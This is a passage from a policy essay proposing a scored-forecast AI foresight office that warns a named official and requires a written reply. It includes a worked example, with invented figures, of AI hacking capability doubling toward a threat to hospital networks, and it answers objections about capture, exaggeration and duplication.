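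The forecasting methods are the best-supported part of this design. Training, teamwork and averaging improved accuracy in the forecasting tournaments and Mandel's experiments, though the gains may be smaller for technology. The proposal to publish the scores rests on a judgement that this should make the office's record harder for supporters or critics to exaggerate.

Case histories, especially those of the atomic bomb warning and the U-2, support delivering forecasts to a named official. Which official to choose is a judgement, but the cases suggest someone who can give orders to several departments and doesn't run the policy that the forecasts will test. That rules out Clayton in his present roles. American lawmakers would probably find it easier to bind a cabinet secretary than the president's personal staff.

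The bomb warning also supports having a second route, since Oliphant and Bush both got round the locked safe, but it doesn't show that the route should lead to a legislature. Finland's committee is the nearest example, and it has never had to handle a warning on this kind of timetable. Ministers may be less frank with an office that also writes to their opponents. Giving legislators the warning only once the official has had time to answer should reduce that risk.

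The evidence for a permanent staff and a founding law is mixed. Temporary panels had the clearest effects on policy, so the office should borrow specialists for single urgent questions. It still needs permanent staff to follow trends and score its forecasts. A founding law would prevent officials from closing the office by memo, but the Office of Technology Assessment had such a law and still closed.

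The written reply has the least evidence to support it. Ministers in Britain and the United States already answer some official advice under similar laws, which shows that governments can tolerate the duty but not that it improves their decisions.

### One trend through the design

Suppose the best public AI model can complete hacking tasks of up to 8 hours by itself, and this limit doubles every six months. Suppose also that experts think a model able to complete 64-hour tasks could break into an ordinary hospital's network without help. Hospitals would need a year to repair their systems. These figures are invented, but the doubling time is close to METR's long-run figure for AI tasks in general.

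Going from 8 hours to 64 takes three doublings, so the danger arrives in month 18. The office publishes this forecast at the start and spends a month working out the options with hospital managers. The warning reaches the health secretary at the end of month one. The reply is due six weeks later, and repairs begin in month three. In the other column, the reply to the same warning takes a year longer. An office that reports only once a year could lose that much time if its warning just missed an edition.

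| | With the design | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs begin | Month 3, at 11 hours | Month 15, at 45 hours |
| Repairs finish | Month 15, at 45 hours | Month 27, at 181 hours |
| Compared with the danger date | 3 months early | 9 months late |

Capability by this measure doubles twice in twelve months, so hospitals face models four times as capable when the repairs finish. The late warning is just as accurate as an early one, and the repairs cost the same.

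The health secretary could also choose to wait. Repairs must start by month six, when the measure is expected to reach 16 hours, so the reply would have to say that the wait ends at that date or that score, whichever comes first. The secretary could wait for the next quarterly measurement, in month three, but hardly for the one after it, in month six.

The design in this example would fail if the trend were faster. With a doubling time of four months, the danger would arrive in month 12, three months before the repairs were finished. The trigger for a year's work would have been 8 hours, the level on the first day, so the office should have warned earlier. Even on the original trend, unreleased models that are three to seven months ahead of public ones would reach the danger level between months 11 and 15, leaving little or no margin even with a prompt reply. The office should therefore use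 its first warning, well before the trigger, to ask for inexpensive steps such as listing the hospitals with the oldest software.

### Objections

The office could come to depend on the companies it studies. The United States is already relying on companies to hire the auditors who will check them. Basing the main forecast on public data would help. Scoring the office's forecasts would expose a consistent bias but not a subject it had avoided, so the legislature's committee should be able to add its own questions to the list, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

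An AI foresight office has an incentive to exaggerate AI, because its budget and reputation grow with the importance of its subject. Forecasts like those in *AI 2027* have sometimes run ahead of events. Scoring the office's forecasts would expose exaggeration. Suppose it answers 80 varied questions a year and gives each event an 80% chance. If those estimates are accurate, about 64 of the events should happen, and the total would usually fall between 57 and 71. If only 50 happened, anyone could see that the office was exaggerating. Four questions a year would not be enough to show this, nor would 80 about the same trend, because those forecasts would mostly be right or wrong together.

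The objection that a new office would duplicate existing work is partly correct. Epoch AI and METR already measure the main trends, the IEA tracks electricity use, and the British and American testing bodies examine models. Another measuring office would waste money and compete for scarce staff. The design therefore leaves measurement to them and concentrates on warnings and replies, which hardly anyone does. A government might not need a new office. Britain's AI Security Institute already writes to the prime minister, so a law requiring scored forecasts and a written reply could add most of the missing parts. In the United States, where three senior people were reported to be leaving the testing centre for the White House in October, a separate office would be safer.

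Kupor raises a related doubt, telling Curi that rigid legislation could quickly become obsolete. That is a reason to keep thresholds out of the law. In this design, the law specifies only who must answer and how soon, and the office can revise its forecasts every quarter.

The hardest objection, from Betts's side of the argument, is that if leaders ignore warnings because of what they already believe, the new office will produce one more report for them to ignore. Replies can become as empty as the reports, since a health secretary's staff could write "we will keep this under review" in ten minutes. The Pentagon's committee may be an example, if it turns out to have only met a few times and submitted a document.

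No procedure can make a leader believe something, but under the reply rule an official who refuses must give a signed reason, and one who waits must say what would end the wait. A later inquiry would then not depend on leaks and memories. The rule would matter most with undecided or busy officials, who are probably more common than those who have made up their minds. It would have little effect on a president who had already chosen a course, as Trump appears to have done on Iran.

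After three years, legislators could test whether the rule was working by reviewing perhaps a dozen warnings and replies, along with the office's scores. If the forecasts had been good but nearly every reply had been a promise to keep watching, without a date or evidence, the sceptics would have been right about the office, and Congress or Parliament could close it.
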